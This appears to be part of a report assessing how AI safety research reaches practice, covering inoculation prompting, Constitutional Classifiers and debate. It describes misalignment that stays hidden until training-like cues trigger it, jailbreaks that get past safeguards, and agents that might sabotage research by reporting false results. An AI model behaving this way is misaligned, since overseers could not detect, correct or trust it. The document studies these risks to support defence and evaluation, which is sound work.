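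Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that common remedies can hide misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured this in a related method, which teaches the model an invented word and uses it to mark the bad examples. The researchers then tested the model with its normal instructions and with three cues that resembled the ones in training:

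| Instructions in the test | Misalignment on familiar tests | Misalignment on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Cue mentioning a quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Cue mentioning a sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Cue mentioning a simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |

If one conversation in ten contained the quarantine cue, average misalignment on the familiar tests would rise only from 0.21 to 0.24, and an assessor who looked at the average would hardly notice the problem. A developer that tested only with normal instructions would miss it completely. The problem could still appear in practice, because businesses write their own instructions for the models they use, and some could resemble a training cue by accident.

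*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a later study, helps to explain which prompts are risky by comparing the internal activity they produced in two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Prompts were more likely to bring back the bad behaviour if they put the model in a state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did, so a developer can't find every risky prompt just by searching for similar words. The study covers only two behaviours, and its evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the internal state causes the relapse.

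An assessor should record both how much inoculation reduces bad behaviour in ordinary use and any bad behaviour that the usual tests no longer detect. The undetected behaviour should be recorded as a harm if it leads a developer to release a model that the developer would otherwise have fixed.

Each October paper probably deserves little counterfactual credit, because without it developers would have learned of the method from the other paper in the same month. *Inoculation prompting* reports that the two groups learned of each other's work in time to agree on a name and coordinate publication. The original paper on emergent misalignment had also already found that asking for insecure code for teaching purposes prevented the wider effect. The two October papers together deserve more credit than their separate counterfactuals suggest, as do the medical trials that could each have persuaded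 a guideline panel alone.

The paper by Wichers and colleagues also links back to the training of researchers. Five of its eleven authors took part through the MATS fellowship, so a reviewer could trace a safety method back to the fellowship. The reviewer would still need evidence that those five would not have done similar research without it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Unlike inoculation, which changes the model itself, Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers, and block dangerous content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) presented them as a way to stop universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. People spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the classifiers.

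This constitution is a list of permitted and forbidden topics, unlike the statement of values that Anthropic uses to align Claude. A language model writes example conversations on each topic, and the classifiers learn from them. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for users to supply them.

One experiment in the paper tested how much the list of permitted topics matters. The team trained classifiers with and without examples generated from that list, and gave both versions the same set of ordinary harmless conversations. Including the generated examples improved robustness by more than 40%. The researchers think the examples helped the classifiers recognise harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A chemistry teacher asking about laboratory safety, for instance, might use many of the same words as somebody planning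 an attack.

A developer has to balance protection against the cost of refusing people who have done nothing wrong. In this invented example, a service receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous:

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |

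The strict setting blocks eight more dangerous requests but refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on what those eight requests could lead to. Running the classifiers also takes computing power, which raises the price of every answer.

For each version in use, an assessor would therefore need to know the share of attacks it stops, the share of harmless requests it refuses and the extra cost of running it. Results from the original experiments may not apply to later versions. For example, the researchers could reduce false alarms by finding topics that the classifiers refused too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining the classifiers.

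An assessor should check the Claude Opus 4 release first, then each later Claude model. Each check should look for a statement of whether the classifiers were running, which topics they covered and whether all customers' requests went through them. This trace does not verify those points and includes no figures from ordinary use.

However, other developers have taken up the idea. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual "constitutional classifier" with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Its constitution has 29 files on harmful topics and 17 on harmless ones, with 2,940 subcategories in total. The files on harmful topics also contain examples of acceptable questions near the boundary. Some files separate figurative language from real threats. This matters for violence, where people often exaggerate, but the file for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons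 makes no exception for figurative language.

HaloGuard, which appeared 18 months after Anthropic's paper, counts as product development at stage 4 because its name and design both draw on the earlier work. It is not yet evidence of adoption, which would require a company to run it in a service that people use. It is also uncertain what would have happened without this research, but developers already used automatic filters for harmful content and would probably have kept using and improving other kinds.

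### Debate between AI systems

All three methods so far assume that somebody can recognise bad behaviour, which may become difficult if AI systems do work that people can't evaluate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by competing to win.

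Suppose one system says a long computer program is safe. A judge can't check the whole program, but a second system can identify a line as dangerous. If the first system defends that line, the second can challenge a step in the defence. Eventually the judge only has to decide a point small enough to check. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth under this kind of questioning.

The paper supports this with a result from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited time can answer questions in the class called NP by checking a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger. A computer can solve PSPACE problems with a reasonable amount of memory, but some might take an enormous amount of time. One example is working out who wins certain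 games when both players make the best possible moves.

The result assumes perfect debaters, which don't exist, so it shows what debate could achieve in principle. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Having two competing systems choose the pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence of whether people can judge arguments in words.

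The original theoretical result allowed the honest debater an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. For a problem of size 50, a method that needs 50² steps takes 2,500, while one that needs 2⁵⁰ takes about a quadrillion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later designed rules under which the honest side can win in a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The rules also work for AI systems that behave partly at random, as language models usually do.

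Theoretical work continues with *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which builds on the 2018 and 2023 papers and a 2025 paper on preventing a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in a complicated argument. Irving is an author of all three earlier papers.

The closest link to deployment comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a company could argue that an AI agent is safe to use for its own research. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument depends on four claims:

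- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while people are using it.
- The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The second claim is the hardest to establish, because a system could also win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) investigates this weakness. Its debates keep each speaker's evidence and conclusion fixed and vary only the style of reasoning that connects them. If the style changes the verdict, the judge must be responding to something other than the evidence. The paper's conclusion that cognitive biases compromise debate is a serious objection to the original proposal, though better rules or training for judges might reduce the problem.

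The safety case by Buhl and colleagues fits better as a primary output that could guide later research than as a policy. Although it comes from a government institute, it is a research paper that lists unsolved problems, and nobody has to follow it. It would become evidence for stage 4 if a developer or regulator adopted debate as part of its requirements. Whether any company uses debate to train a released model is unverified.

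On this evidence, the payback from debate is mainly academic. It has added to theory and given other researchers specific questions to work on. Evaluators using the payback framework can record this without treating the research as a failure, as they do for laboratory studies in medicine. But a funder that ranked projects by the furthest stage they had reached would put debate last, even though it is mainly meant for supervising systems more capable than those of 2018.

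The finding about biased judges should also count as a benefit, and the original paper deserves some credit for that finding because it identified the judge's reliability as something to test.

### The four traces compared

| Line of work | Furthest stage with evidence | Evidence grade | Categories filled | Time taken | Likely counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Stage 5: production training of ChatGPT | Use: claimed by the authors' own company. Effect: published comparison | Knowledge; research targeting; product development; some safety benefits; economic benefits likely but not measured | 5 years 5 months from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT | Others would probably have developed it later; imitation alone might have given part of the benefit |
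| Inoculation prompting | Stage 3: research; production use unverified | Published comparisons in experiments | Knowledge; research targeting | About a month from the first papers to Anthropic's study | Little change without either of the October papers, because the other would have appeared |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Stage 4: HaloGuard; use with Claude unverified | Influence on HaloGuard: confirmed by the adopter. Effect: published comparison in an experiment | Knowledge; product development | 18 months from the paper to HaloGuard | Developers would probably have improved other filters |
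| Debate | Stage 3: research; production use unverified | Published comparison in a small experiment; mathematical results | Knowledge; research targeting | 7 years from the 2018 paper to the safety case sketch | Less theoretical work on debate; no known change to a released model |

The times in the table measure different things, so they don't show that inoculation prompting spread faster than the 2017 method. If someone checks the right system card, an "unverified" entry could also change, which would move that line of work to a later stage even though the research itself hadn't changed.

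These four cases cannot show how often developers adopt safety research. They are all prominent, and each began at a leading AI company or with researchers connected to one. Papers that nobody followed up could not have been selected. Even if the four had been chosen at random, one confirmed adoption among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 81%.
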